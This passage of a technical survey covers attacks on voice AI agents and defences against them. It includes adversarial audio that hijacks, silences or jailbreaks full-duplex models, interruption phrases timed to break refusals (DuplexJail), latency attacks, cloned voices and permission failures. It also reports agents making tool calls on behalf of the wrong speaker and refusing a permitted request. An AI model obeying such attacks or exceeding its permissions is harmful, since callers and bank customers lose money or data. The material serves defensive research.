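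The weights of most commercial voice agents are secret, so the threat to them depends largely on whether a sound computed on one model works on another. Chen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on open models and tried them on agents hosted by Microsoft and Mistral. Xie and colleagues tested noises computed on one speech recogniser against others.

| Computed on | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|
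| Phi-4-Multimodal | Microsoft's hosted version | Tool misuse in 58% of trials |
| Voxtral Mini | Mistral's hosted version | Tool misuse in 65% of trials |
| Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small (same audio encoder, larger language model) | Tool misuse in 41% of trials |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT (similar recogniser) | Word error rate of up to 19%, against 2% without attack |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT | Whisper (different design) | Word error rate within about 1.5 points of the usual 4% |

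The first two rows barely count as transfer, since the company had published the model or a close relative of it. The percentages for the hosted agents also exclude attacks that failed on the open model. Success rates fell most in transfer when the attack required a precise output. Voxtral Small, for example, gave users the attacker's web link in only 14 percent of trials.

Similarity of design seems to matter most, and sharing an audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers for the language model, may be enough for an attack to work. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) computed a universal noise to make the encoder's output for any speech it was added to resemble the output for a target command. They did not use the language model in the search. Qwen2-Audio then reported the target command in 72.8 to 92.6 percent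 of cases on average, depending on the command. Its encoder is a version of Whisper's, which anyone can download, and a company could combine the same encoder with a secret language model. Ziv and colleagues did not test such a product, but the Voxtral Small result suggests that such an attack could work.

Whisper's resistance in the last row is not reassuring either, because those noises came from recognisers built quite differently. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) started from a small Whisper model and reports that the resulting audio also misled other sizes of Whisper. Human listeners still transcribed the audio with a word error rate of 5.47 percent.

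### A full-duplex agent under attack

All the models so far waited for a complete piece of audio. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, instead attacked a full-duplex agent modelled on Moshi, with noise limited by the masking threshold. The attacker knew all the weights and had one of three goals:

- In a hijack, the agent gives a reply that the attacker chose. This succeeded in 91.7 percent of trials.
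- Forced silence means that the agent is active for less than 5 percent of a ten-second period. This succeeded in 88.4 percent.
- Harmful compliance means that the agent starts to help with a dangerous spoken request that it should refuse. This succeeded in 76.2 percent, using a three-second sound placed before the request. Here the attacker is the user.

These results are for digital input. When Shamsaie and Modarressi simulated loudspeaker playback in a medium-sized room, hijacks succeeded in 46.3 percent of trials. The success rate was 52.8 percent in a smaller room with less echo, and 29.4 percent in the medium-sized room with background chatter. Echo spreads the noise over time and chatter masks it, so the fine detail the search relied on doesn't reach the model intact.

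Nearly half of the attempts is still a high rate, but the attacker knew the model completely and computed each hijack for a particular recording of the user's speech. The rate therefore doesn't show how often a stranger in a café could hijack an agent. In a live call, the attacker would need to know the customer's words, and exactly how they would sound, before the customer spoke. The simulation also leaves out real equipment. Schwarzer and colleagues, whose own simulations have the same gap, point out that loudspeaker distortion, automatic volume control and compression could all weaken such a noise.

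However, a longer search might achieve more than 46.3 percent in the simulated rooms. Sadasivan and colleagues' noises still worked with a real laptop and phone, although on a different model and without competing speech. For now, attackers have easier options, such as the ultrasonic commands in the previous section, which require no access to model weights.

### Training with noise shaped like the attack

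Shamsaie and Modarressi's defence, psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing (PALS), is a form of extra training that adds random noise in two places. The first is the incoming sound, where the noise follows the masking threshold, so it is strongest where an attacker could add the most sound without it being heard.

The second place is inside the codec. A Moshi-style codec describes each 80 ms of sound with a list of numbers and then replaces the list with the closest entries from fixed codebooks. An attack has to push the list far enough to change the chosen entries. PALS adds noise to the list before this step, mainly in the directions in which ordinary speech already varies, and trains the model to give the same answer anyway:

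training loss = ordinary loss + β × KL(answer to clean input ‖ answer to noisy input)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the model assigns each possible answer the same probability for the clean and noisy inputs. The constant β sets the weight of this agreement relative to answer quality.

The table compares PALS with other defences against an attacker who knew about each defence and adapted to it. Speech quality is an automatic estimate on a five-point scale, measured without an attack.

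| Defence | Hijack | Forced silence | Harmful compliance | Hijack in simulated room | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 46.3% | 3.91 |
| Denoiser in front of the agent (Demucs) | 53.7% | 49.2% | 44.6% | 18.9% | 3.84 |
| Training with plain random noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 21.7% | 3.78 |
| Input smoothing | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 3.62 |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 3.70 |
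| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 3.82 |

Input smoothing adds random noise to the sound while the agent is in use, to mask the fine detail of the attack. The noise also masks some of the speech, which explains why input smoothing has the lowest quality in the table. Adversarial training computes fresh attacks during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. This takes about 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.4 times for PALS, which never computes an attack. Neither PALS nor adversarial training slows the agent down once it is running.

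The shape of the noise accounts for part of the improvement. Hijacks succeeded in 14.9 percent of trials without the noise that follows the masking threshold, in 13.6 percent when the noise inside the codec was equally strong in all directions, and in 12.7 percent without the agreement term. All three versions still did better than adversarial training.

A language model judged whether a hijack had succeeded, which could introduce errors. Forced silence, which is measured by how much the agent spoke and needs no judge, fell almost eightfold, so the improvement is probably not an artefact of the judging.

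A success rate of 4.7 percent in a simulated room may still be too high for a bank. With ten independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 38 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on the same agent in the same room are unlikely to be fully independent, but a broadcast that reached thousands of agents could succeed against some of them even at a low rate.

### Measured resistance and guaranteed resistance

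The 8.3 percent figure covers only the attacks that Shamsaie and Modarressi tried. Someone may find a better attack, as others have for many published defences in this field. They therefore also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it applies to a different version of the system.

That version makes each decision 1,000 times, with fresh random noise inside the codec, and takes the most common result. If one result leads by a large enough margin, a small change to the codec's numbers cannot overturn it, however the attacker found the change. For changes within the radius that Shamsaie and Modarressi highlight, this guarantee holds for 47 percent of decisions, and the margin is too small for the rest.

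The guarantee covers added noise up to about −26 dB relative to the masking threshold, which is a quarter of one percent of the power the threshold allows. The attacks in the study used −20 to 0 dB, so the guarantee covers none of them. The −26 dB figure is approximate because converting a change in the codec's numbers into a change in sound relies on an estimate of how sensitive the encoder is.

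The repetition also rules out live use. At the 35 ms of computation per frame reported for Moshi, 1,000 runs in sequence would take 35 s for every 80 ms of conversation. Running them in parallel would avoid the wait but require about 1,000 times the hardware. A bank that deployed PALS would be using the fast version, which has good test results but no guarantee.

The evidence for PALS also comes from a single paper on one type of model, trained and tested on English conversations between two people. Nobody has yet shown that PALS works for GPT-Live or for a cascade, or that it works against an attack played through a real loudspeaker.

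### Attacking the denoiser

Demucs did worst of the defences against digital attacks because an attacker who knows about a denoiser can account for it when searching for an attack. Attackers can also target the denoiser itself. Schwarzer and colleagues computed noises that made four open denoisers, including Demucs, turn clear speech into gibberish, both in nearly clean recordings and in noisy or echoing ones.

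Listeners could transcribe the altered recordings reasonably well before denoising, but recognised almost no words after denoising with any of the three models in the listening test. A customer on such a call would hear nothing wrong, while the agent would receive unintelligible speech.

The fourth denoiser, Full-SubNet+, resisted the attack better, but only because its calculations became numerically unstable during the search. Schwarzer and colleagues expect an attacker to overcome this instability easily. In simulated rooms, the attack still worked on the other three denoisers, though it added a slight crackle.

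Several results favour the defender. A noise computed for one denoiser had little effect on another, and no inaudible noise worked well on many different sentences. Attempts to make a denoiser produce a chosen sentence scored well on automatic measures, but the sentence was barely audible in the output. Each attack took about an hour of computation and required the exact speech in advance. Schwarzer and colleagues note that some calls consist largely of stock phrases, which would make the speech easier to predict. A bank's confirmation step is one example, although the attacker would still have to match the customer's voice and timing.

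Adding random noise before the denoiser weakened the attack, but only at levels that also harmed normal performance. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest switching at random between several denoisers, because attacks on one transfer poorly to the others. Using the denoised sound only for barge-in detection would also limit the damage: an attacker could still interfere with when the agent stops talking, but garbled denoiser output would no longer change the amount or the payee.

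## Interruptions, slow-downs and late safety checks

An attacker can sometimes use ordinary speech instead of computed noise if the speech arrives when the agent handles it badly, such as just after the agent has begun to refuse a request.

### Talking over a refusal

A user can speak to a full-duplex model while it is refusing a request. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of such an interruption matters when the user is the attacker.

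The phrases Roh and colleagues used resemble response prefilling, an attack on text models in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A caller cannot write into a voice model's output, so the phrases arrive as user speech. They don't mention the request, so an attacker can record one phrase and reuse it with any request.

The researchers played 720 harmful requests in a synthetic voice to four open full-duplex models. They took 520 from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two standard collections for testing whether models refuse. They then played the same recorded phrase as the request ended, 0.5 or 1.0 s later, or after the model had finished its reply and been silent for 0.9 s. A classifier labelled the transcript of each full response as harmful or not. The table shows the share of harmful responses for the most effective phrase,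 averaged over three runs.

| Model and request set | No phrase | As the request ends | 0.5 s later | 1.0 s later | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5% | 29.3% | 38.2% | 40.3% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4% | 39.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 15.3% | 40.3% |
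| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 25.7% |

PersonaPlex-RL is PersonaPlex with extra training to make its conversation smoother. Both models had instructions to refuse harmful requests. FLM-Audio's released software does not accept such instructions, and BayLing-Duplex broke down when it received them, so the models' starting rates are not comparable.

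### How much of the rise is timing?

On AdvBench, harmful responses from PersonaPlex rose by 33.8 percentage points when the phrase came 1.0 s after the request. The same phrase raised them by 24.7 points when it came after the reply, where it interrupted nothing. The rise therefore splits into

33.8 points = 24.7 (the phrase as an ordinary follow-up) + 9.1 (its arrival during the reply)

By this calculation, about 73 percent of the rise for PersonaPlex is due to the phrase and 27 percent to the timing, and the split is the same for PersonaPlex-RL. If the comparison is instead with a phrase played as the request ends, timing accounts for 33 percent of the rise for PersonaPlex and 22 percent for PersonaPlex-RL.

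The timing effect was not consistent on HarmBench. PersonaPlex's rate of harmful responses was 2.0 points higher at 0.5 s than after the reply, but 3.2 points lower at 1.0 s. PersonaPlex-RL gave the most harmful responses when the phrase came as the request ended, before most of the reply. With only 200 requests, differences this small could be chance. The phrase itself raised the rate by 8.5 to 15.5 points in the two control conditions, which is less likely to be chance.

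The AdvBench results may also overstate the effect of timing. Roh and colleagues chose their phrases by testing candidates on PersonaPlex with AdvBench requests, and they played each candidate only as an interruption, so they could have missed phrases that work best as follow-ups. It is also unclear how often PersonaPlex received the follow-up. The paper gives no figure for this, but FLM-Audio received the follow-up in only 48.1 percent of AdvBench trials. If PersonaPlex missed some too, the 9.1-point difference partly reflects phrases that were never played.

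The wording of an interruption mattered far more than its timing. In the selection test, which held the timing rule constant, the rate of harmful responses ranged from 0 to 37.9 percent across the eight phrases the paper lists. Four of the eight lowered the rate below the 6.2 percent measured without interruption, so interrupting a refusal does not in itself weaken it.

The attacker also doesn't need to time the phrase precisely to the refusal. In another condition, software monitored the model's text for expressions such as "I cannot" and played the phrase in the next 80 ms frame. PersonaPlex gave harmful responses in 35.6 percent of AdvBench trials, slightly fewer than when the phrase was played after a fixed 1.0 s delay. That figure covers all trials, including those where the software found no refusal to interrupt; it found one in about 84 percent. An attacker without access to the model's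 text would therefore lose little. The effect was largest at a delay of about 1 s, but both PersonaPlex models stayed above their baseline rates of harmful responses even when the phrase came up to 10 s after the request.

### Models that did not follow the pattern

The phrase that worked on PersonaPlex had almost no effect on FLM-Audio. A different phrase, played 0.5 s after the request, raised FLM-Audio's harmful responses from 19.3 to 29.6 percent on AdvBench and from 6.5 to 20.2 percent on HarmBench. The effect was gone at 1.0 s. The phrase probably reached FLM-Audio before it began to reply, rather than interrupting it. Using recordings without the phrase, Roh and colleagues estimated that FLM-Audio would have started its reply by 0.5 s in only 5.4 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent for PersonaPlex. FLM-Audio may have treated the phrase as the end of the request.

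BayLing-Duplex helped with 41.2 percent of harmful AdvBench requests without any interrupting phrase, but only 15.3 percent when interrupted at 1.0 s. Roh and colleagues caution that this drop doesn't show stronger safety, because an interruption may simply cut the model's answer short. The follow-up condition supports that reading, since the rate was 40.3 percent when the model could finish its reply before hearing the phrase.

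Overlap alone doesn't explain the differences between models either. Two seconds after the request, all four models would have been mid-reply in at least 97.5 percent of trials, yet they responded differently.

The experiment covers only what the four models said, not actions such as taking money from a bank account. Roh and colleagues tested no commercial models and no defences. Their phrases that aren't tied to a particular request can look harmless to a filter that judges each remark separately, so the filter has to read them together with the request the agent was refusing a second earlier.

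### Safety lost in training for smoother conversation

Developers want full-duplex models to wait through pauses, answer promptly and stop talking when a user interrupts. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, trained Moshi and PersonaPlex to do this with reinforcement learning. The model listens to a short clip from a conversation between two people and produces several continuations. A program scores each one on its timing, and training makes the better-scoring continuations more likely. If the speaker in a clip hesitates, for example, the model is rewarded for staying silent. A language model also scores whether replies are relevant and natural, but no part of the reward concerns safety.

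Training on either set of conversations improved PersonaPlex's timing. Its average delay before taking its turn fell from 0.22 s to 0.08 s with Fisher, a collection of telephone calls between randomly paired people, and to 0.09 s with Seamless, which includes both improvising actors and ordinary participants. It also started talking during fewer of the user's pauses.

A model's safety depended on the conversations it was trained on. In the safety task of Full-Duplex-Bench-v2, an examiner makes hazardous requests over several turns, and a language model scores how well the tested model recognises the hazard and keeps to its safety limits.

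| Model | Before training | After training on Fisher | After training on Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.28 |

Both versions of PersonaPlex became about equally quick, so speed is unlikely to have lowered the Fisher score. Ohashi and colleagues attribute the drop to the style of the telephone calls, in which strangers chat agreeably and seldom refuse each other anything. In their example, the Fisher version responds to a harmful request with fragments such as "Yeah", which a listener would take as encouragement. However, the original PersonaPlex also failed to refuse that request. The drop of 0.26 is also small. All the task scores in the paper are multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 conversations per task, so a few bad conversations could account for much of the drop.

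The Seamless version seems safe by this test, but it is the same PersonaPlex-RL that Roh and colleagues attacked, and it did worse than the original in their tests. It gave more harmful responses on AdvBench without any added phrase (9.4 against 6.5 percent), with a follow-up (37.9 against 31.2) and with an interruption at 1.0 s (48.7 against 40.3). A developer who checked only the conversation scores would have missed this increase in harmful responses. Since the gap also appears when nobody interrupts, better handling of interruptions can't be the whole cause. The model may have become generally more willing to go along with what it hears.

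Kyutai, which developed Moshi, repeats the warning about conversational style in *moshika rl seamless*, the description published with the retrained Moshi, and names safety rewards as a direction for future work. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, by Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, gives some reason to expect such rewards to help. It reports that a full-duplex model's replies became safer and more factual after tuning on preferences about both what it said and when. Training on live conversation therefore appears compatible with safety, provided the rewards cover more than timing.

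### Sounds that make a recogniser write too much

Attackers can also aim to cause delay. The muting attacks in the previous section made recognisers produce their end marker too soon. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) instead computes a faint noise that makes the marker unlikely, so that the recogniser keeps producing text. The part of the model that writes the text must run again for each extra word or part of a word, so a longer transcript takes longer to arrive.

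The attack requires the model's weights. The researchers added the noise to sound files. The table shows averages for LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading English aloud.

| Recogniser | Pieces of text, clean | Pieces of text, attacked | Time, clean | Time, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22 | 1,001 | 0.22 s | 8.72 s |
| Speech2Text2 | 24 | 153 | 0.57 s | 10.72 s |
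| Whisper | 23 | 43 | 0.38 s | 0.64 s |

On another set of recordings, Speech2Text's average time rose by 4,069 percent, from 0.24 to 10.09 s. Random noise of similar strength usually made little difference, so the slow-down came from the search, not noise in general. Whisper slowed much less, with average increases of 60 to 69 percent, although its slowest attacked clip took 6 s.

Even the smaller delay could matter in the earlier transfer example, where an agent that acts on the partial transcript receives the word "no" about 0.5 s before the money moves. An extra half-second of recognition would use up that time. Whisper's average increase of between 0.19 and 0.26 s would leave just enough time to stop the transfer, but a clip near the worst case would let it go through. The attacker would need to add the right noise to speech the customer has not yet spoken, which is difficult because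 of the problems Xie and colleagues encountered.

A slow-down can also delay other callers when a server handles many calls at once. Speech2Text took an average of 10.09 s per attacked clip, long enough to process about 40 clean ones.

These three recognisers date from 2020 to 2022 and received complete recordings, so the percentages do not carry over to streaming recognisers or speech-to-speech models. Design also makes a large difference, because some recognisers produce a fixed amount of raw output per second of audio and then delete the surplus, so they have no end marker for an attacker to postpone. Moshi likewise takes one step per 80 ms frame. An attacker might make such a model talk for longer, or make an agent like GPT-Live delegate a needlessly long task, but would need another way to slow down the voice itself.

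### Output caps and time limits

The simplest protection is to cap the number of tokens the recogniser can output. Haque and colleagues set the cap at 1,001 tokens in most tests, and every attacked Speech2Text clip from LibriSpeech reached it. The widely cited 4,000 percent increase in latency therefore depends partly on the cap. Each extra token took about 8.7 ms, so a cap of 100 would have kept average latency near 0.9 s.

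Caps are useful even without an attacker. In a third set of recordings, Speech2Text also produced 1,001 pieces for at least one clean clip, and the slowest clean clip took 8.8 s.

A cap on transcript length should grow with the length of the audio. "Send two hundred euros to Anna" is six words in two seconds, and nobody says sixty words in that time. An agent also needs a time limit, because some models take longer to produce each token, so a cap on text alone doesn't limit the delay. Speech2Text2 needed more time for 153 tokens than Speech2Text did for 1,001.

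A lower limit stops more attacks but also rejects more harmless speech. Whisper's slowest clean LibriSpeech clip took 1.33 s, so a 1 s limit would reject some harmless speech. A 2 s limit would accept every clean clip in that set and stop the slowest attacked clips, which took 2.07 to 2.29 s, but it would miss the average attack, which took 0.64 s.

How the agent responds when a limit runs out matters as much as the limit's length. A transcript that stops at the cap can look like a complete order even though it may be missing the customer's correction or include words that nobody said. The agent should discard it and ask again. Any transfer waiting at the commit point should stay there, since releasing it after a time-out would give the attacker the result they wanted from the delay.

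### Checks that finish after the sentence

A chat service can briefly hold back a written answer while a filter checks it, but speech is heard as it plays and cannot be taken back. Many statements become harmful only near the end, so a filter that waits for the full sentence will be more accurate but will give its result later.

Suppose the bank's agent mistakenly tells a stranger, "The balance on that account is four thousand two hundred euros." The sentence lasts 3.5 s, and the amount begins at 1.8 s. The filter takes 0.3 s to decide, and the order to stop takes another 0.1 s to reach the phone. If the filter waits for the whole sentence, the order arrives at 3.9 s, 0.4 s after the stranger has heard everything.

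One remedy is to hold the audio back by a fixed time before playing it. To keep the whole amount secret, the agent needs

hold time = end of the words the filter needs + checking time + stopping time − start of the secret

With the whole-sentence filter, the hold time is 3.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 1.8 = 2.1 s. A filter that checks every half-second might detect the problem at 2.5 s, after "four thousand", which would reduce the hold time to 1.1 s.

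| Filter | Audio held back | What the stranger hears |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the whole sentence | No | The full balance |
| Checks every 0.5 s | No | "Four thousand" and part of the next word |
| Waits for the whole sentence | 2.1 s | Nothing of the amount |
| Checks every 0.5 s | 1.1 s | Nothing of the amount |

A filter could act even sooner, on the words "the balance on that account is", but it would then also block answers to customers who ask for their own balance, because those answers contain the same words. A filter that waits for less speech will stop legitimate answers more often.

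The example assumes that the model produces sound about as fast as it plays, roughly as Moshi does. A cascade has an advantage because its language model may write the whole sentence within a fraction of a second, so a filter can check the text while the synthesiser is still on the first few words. If writing takes 0.2 s and checking and stopping take 0.4 s, the order to stop arrives more than a second before the amount is spoken, even with no hold.

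Some checks also need less speech than others. For example, the classifier OpenAI uses to detect GPT-4o speaking in an unapproved voice doesn't have to wait until the sentence's meaning is clear.

### Holding audio back or cutting it off

Holding every reply back by 2.1 s would keep the customer from ever hearing the blocked words, but it would add 42 s of silence to a call with 20 replies. It would also undo much of the benefit of a full-duplex model, because a backchannel or a quick "yes" is useless two seconds late.

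Cutting the audio off keeps the conversation quick but lets the caller hear part of the answer. That may be tolerable for a swear word, but the first half of an account balance or a dangerous instruction may be what the attacker wanted, and an attacker who records the call can try again to get the rest. If the filter wrongly stops the agent after "I've sent two hundred euros", the customer doesn't know whether the payment went through and may ask for it again.

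Neither method undoes an action, so a system has to check a tool call separately, before the commit point. For the balance, it is also better to check earlier, in the bank's software, which can refuse to give the agent the figure.

A developer can combine the two methods by holding audio back only when the conversation looks risky. A check on the user's request can detect that risk while the user is still speaking, without delaying ordinary replies. The interruptions in *DuplexJail* show the limit of this approach, because the conversation can become risky after the reply has started.

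### What OpenAI reports for GPT-Live

According to OpenAI, GPT-Live's safety system checks both the user's speech and the model's output during the call. When it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. The system card gives no figures for how long the checks take or how much users hear before the system intervenes, and it doesn't specify whether any audio is held until it has been checked.

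OpenAI reports how safely the models answer difficult prompts. The table compares GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Category | Real users' prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real users' prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
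| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The gain on illicit behaviour is large in both sets. OpenAI says the drop in emotional reliance on real prompts is not statistically significant. GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, scores 0.94 and 0.97 on illicit behaviour but 0.84 and 0.81 on mental health.

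The comparison somewhat favours the new models because OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases where the old models had not given ideal answers. A different model would probably have done better on some of them even without being safer overall. For the same reason, the scores don't estimate how often GPT-Live gives unsafe answers in everyday use. OpenAI regards the real prompts as the subtler test because they include longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model.

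These scores rate only the content of an answer. When the answer is safe, the filter has nothing to block, so the scores don't show whether it can stop an unsafe answer in time. OpenAI's human testers worked on the models with the system-level protections switched off, which is a good way to find weaknesses in the training but doesn't test how quickly those protections act. The card also has no results for phrases timed to interrupt a refusal.

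In July, OpenAI judged the voice models' cybersecurity risk to be highly constrained, partly because they could not run code and had limited access to tools. It promised to reassess the risk before enabling more tools. Developers can now pair GPT-Live-1 with their own models and tools. Delegated work gets the safeguards of whichever model does it, so the protection in a bank's agent depends on both GPT-Live and the background model the bank chooses. The July scores also don't cover GPT-Live-1.1, which has a separate system card listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

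## Confirming the speaker and the action

Some checks still work when an agent has misheard its user or obeyed an attacker, because they don't depend on the audio. A daily spending limit, a button on the customer's phone and a query to the bank's records are examples. Xu and colleagues list the questions a voice agent must be able to answer about any action with consequences. Four of them apply directly to "Send two hundred euros to Anna":

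- Who spoke?
- Was the speaker addressing the agent?
- Is this speaker allowed to order this transfer?
- Did the transfer have the intended result?

Recognising the customer's voice doesn't establish that they are addressing the agent, because they may be talking to a friend. Authorisation doesn't establish that an order went through either, because the payment can still fail at the bank.

Voice agents still often fail to distinguish the caller from background speech. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 agents on simulated calls to an electricity company. The agents completed 38.7 percent of calls without background sound, but only 8.6 percent with a television playing at 0.3 percent of a reference level of speech energy. Some agents answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken. At least two ran without noise reduction, so better settings might help,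 but the remaining checks still have to work when an agent mistakes a broadcast for the caller.

### Recognising the voice

Speaker verification tests whether a voice belongs to a particular person. It works in three steps:

1. At enrolment, the customer speaks for a while. A neural network turns the recording into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and the bank stores it.
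2. When somebody gives an order, the network produces a second embedding. The system compares the two using cosine similarity, as CADV does.
3. The system accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a threshold.

A higher threshold admits fewer impostors but rejects the real customer more often. Researchers summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, as they do for device-directedness detection.

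Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.14 percent on a standard test of English media recordings. They tested 18 public systems in 11 kinds of conditions, such as distant microphones, different devices and overlapping voices. The best averaged 9.96 percent. They did not tune the systems to each condition, so a bank that tuned a system to its own phone line could get a lower error rate.

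Speaker verification is less accurate on short speech. On one set of recordings, the 18 systems had an average equal error rate of 4.7 percent with 3 s of speech and 31.2 percent with 0.5 s. A spoken "yes" lasts about half a second, so verification is least reliable on the word that confirms a payment. The system could use the whole call instead, but then the customer's earlier speech could mask a "yes" from somebody else.

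Cloned voices defeat verification more directly. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the verifier's threshold so that it accepted only one ordinary impostor in 10,000, but it still accepted 43.1 to 82.7 percent of the cloned speech, depending on the program.

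A detector for synthetic speech can be much less accurate when the audio is noisy or comes from a synthesiser it wasn't trained on. Hong and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 0.83 percent on speech from the cloning programs used in training and 24.84 percent on speech from eight other synthesisers. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the same as for the television in the first section, the error rate on the programs used in training rose to 16.24 percent. Training with added noise reduced it to 2.55 percent, but an attacker can still choose a synthesiser that is new to the detector.

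The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), state that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used" for authentication. The guidelines cover authentication in general, not voice agents specifically. They allow other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only together with a physical device, and require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better. That rate applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate the victim. Hong and colleagues' verifier was set to the same rate, and its performance shows that meeting this requirement is little evidence that a system can reject cloned voices.

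Shared devices add another difficulty. Liu and colleagues point out that many agents serve several people or passing users, who are unlikely to enrol. The conversational model may not be able to tell these speakers apart itself. In *VoxPrivacy* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni and another speech model judged whether two clips came from the same person with about 50 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

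### Permissions the model cannot change

Permission checks are only as reliable as the identity they receive. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial voice agents on 408 tasks in which two to seven simulated people with different permissions shared one agent. The agent had to name the requester in every tool call. The software checked the named person's permissions but did not verify that the agent had named the right person.

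Depending on the agent, 21.81 to 71.81 percent of sessions had at least one tool call that conflicted with what the speaker wanted or was allowed to do. In a restaurant example, a guest called Cameron, who had no permission to use any tool, asked for the party size. Gemini 3.8 Live twice looked up the reservation under another guest's name. It also refused a third guest's permitted request to split the bill because the software had just denied that guest something else.

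Unauthorised calls can go unnoticed because the final result is often right. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 65.4 percent of the tasks, but only 52.5 percent without such a call. Seeduplex 3.0 completed 50.0 percent, but only 26.0 percent without one.

A safer design takes the identity from a source the model cannot edit. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the account tools refused to work until the caller had given an account number, a full name and one more detail, such as a postal code. The check locked after three failed attempts. Once the caller passed, later tools used the verified account automatically, so the model never supplied an account number to them. The agents complied with the check in 99.0 percent of calls, though that figure includes calls in which the caller never passed it. The customer also has to pass only once per call, so a visitor who speaks afterward gets the same access.

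Spending limits reduce the damage when every earlier check fails. If the bank lets the voice agent pay existing payees up to a total of 300 euros a day, a hidden order to send 5,000 euros fails however convincing it sounds. The limit has to apply to the daily total because an attacker could get around a limit on single payments by repeating them. The agent must also have no tool for changing the limit, or a hidden order could raise it. The limit causes no delay for customers who stay within it, and the others can use the bank's app.

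### Reading back the details

In a read-back, the agent repeats the important details and waits for an answer before it acts. Bogavelli and colleagues treat this as standard practice for codes, dates, amounts and spelled names, even when the transcript shows that the agent has the right value. A recogniser can write the same text for two different sounds, so the customer can hear a mismatch that doesn't appear in the transcript. For "fifteen", the agent can add "one five", which is harder to confuse with "fifty" on a noisy line.

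The agent can also ask about only the words it may have misheard. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) trained a model to find words that the recogniser would probably get right in cleaner audio. The agent then quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. This reduced the word error rate by up to a relative 24 percent.

The detector misses too many errors to protect a payment on its own. When it was set so that 70 percent of the pieces of text it flagged were real errors, it found between 10.0 and 49.4 percent of the errors across four collections of conversations. A bank should therefore read back the amount and payee even when the recogniser's confidence score is high.

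Agents often ask for confirmation at the wrong moments. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had people score retail and telecom conversations. In the basic retail setting, agents scored only 0.64 to 0.67 out of 1 for confirming irreversible actions before carrying them out, and fewer than half of the confirmations they requested were necessary. The scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored the telecom conversations, they gave about a sixth of the human score for the safety of irreversible actions.

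### When a spoken "yes" adds no security

Reading an order back protects against mishearing because the customer knows what the order should be. It protects against an attacker only if the customer is listening and objects before somebody else says "yes". The Echo in Portland mistook background conversation for a confirmation, and a hidden loudspeaker could give an order, wait for the question and play "yes". If the customer has left the room, asking for confirmation delays the attack by a few seconds but doesn't prevent it.

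Asking for a random phrase instead of "yes" stops an attacker who has only a recording, because the recording won't contain the right words. NIST calls this property replay resistance. But a live voice clone can say any phrase, and anyone in the room can hear what the agent asks for. If the phrase appears only on the customer's phone, speaking it at least shows that the speaker can see that phone.

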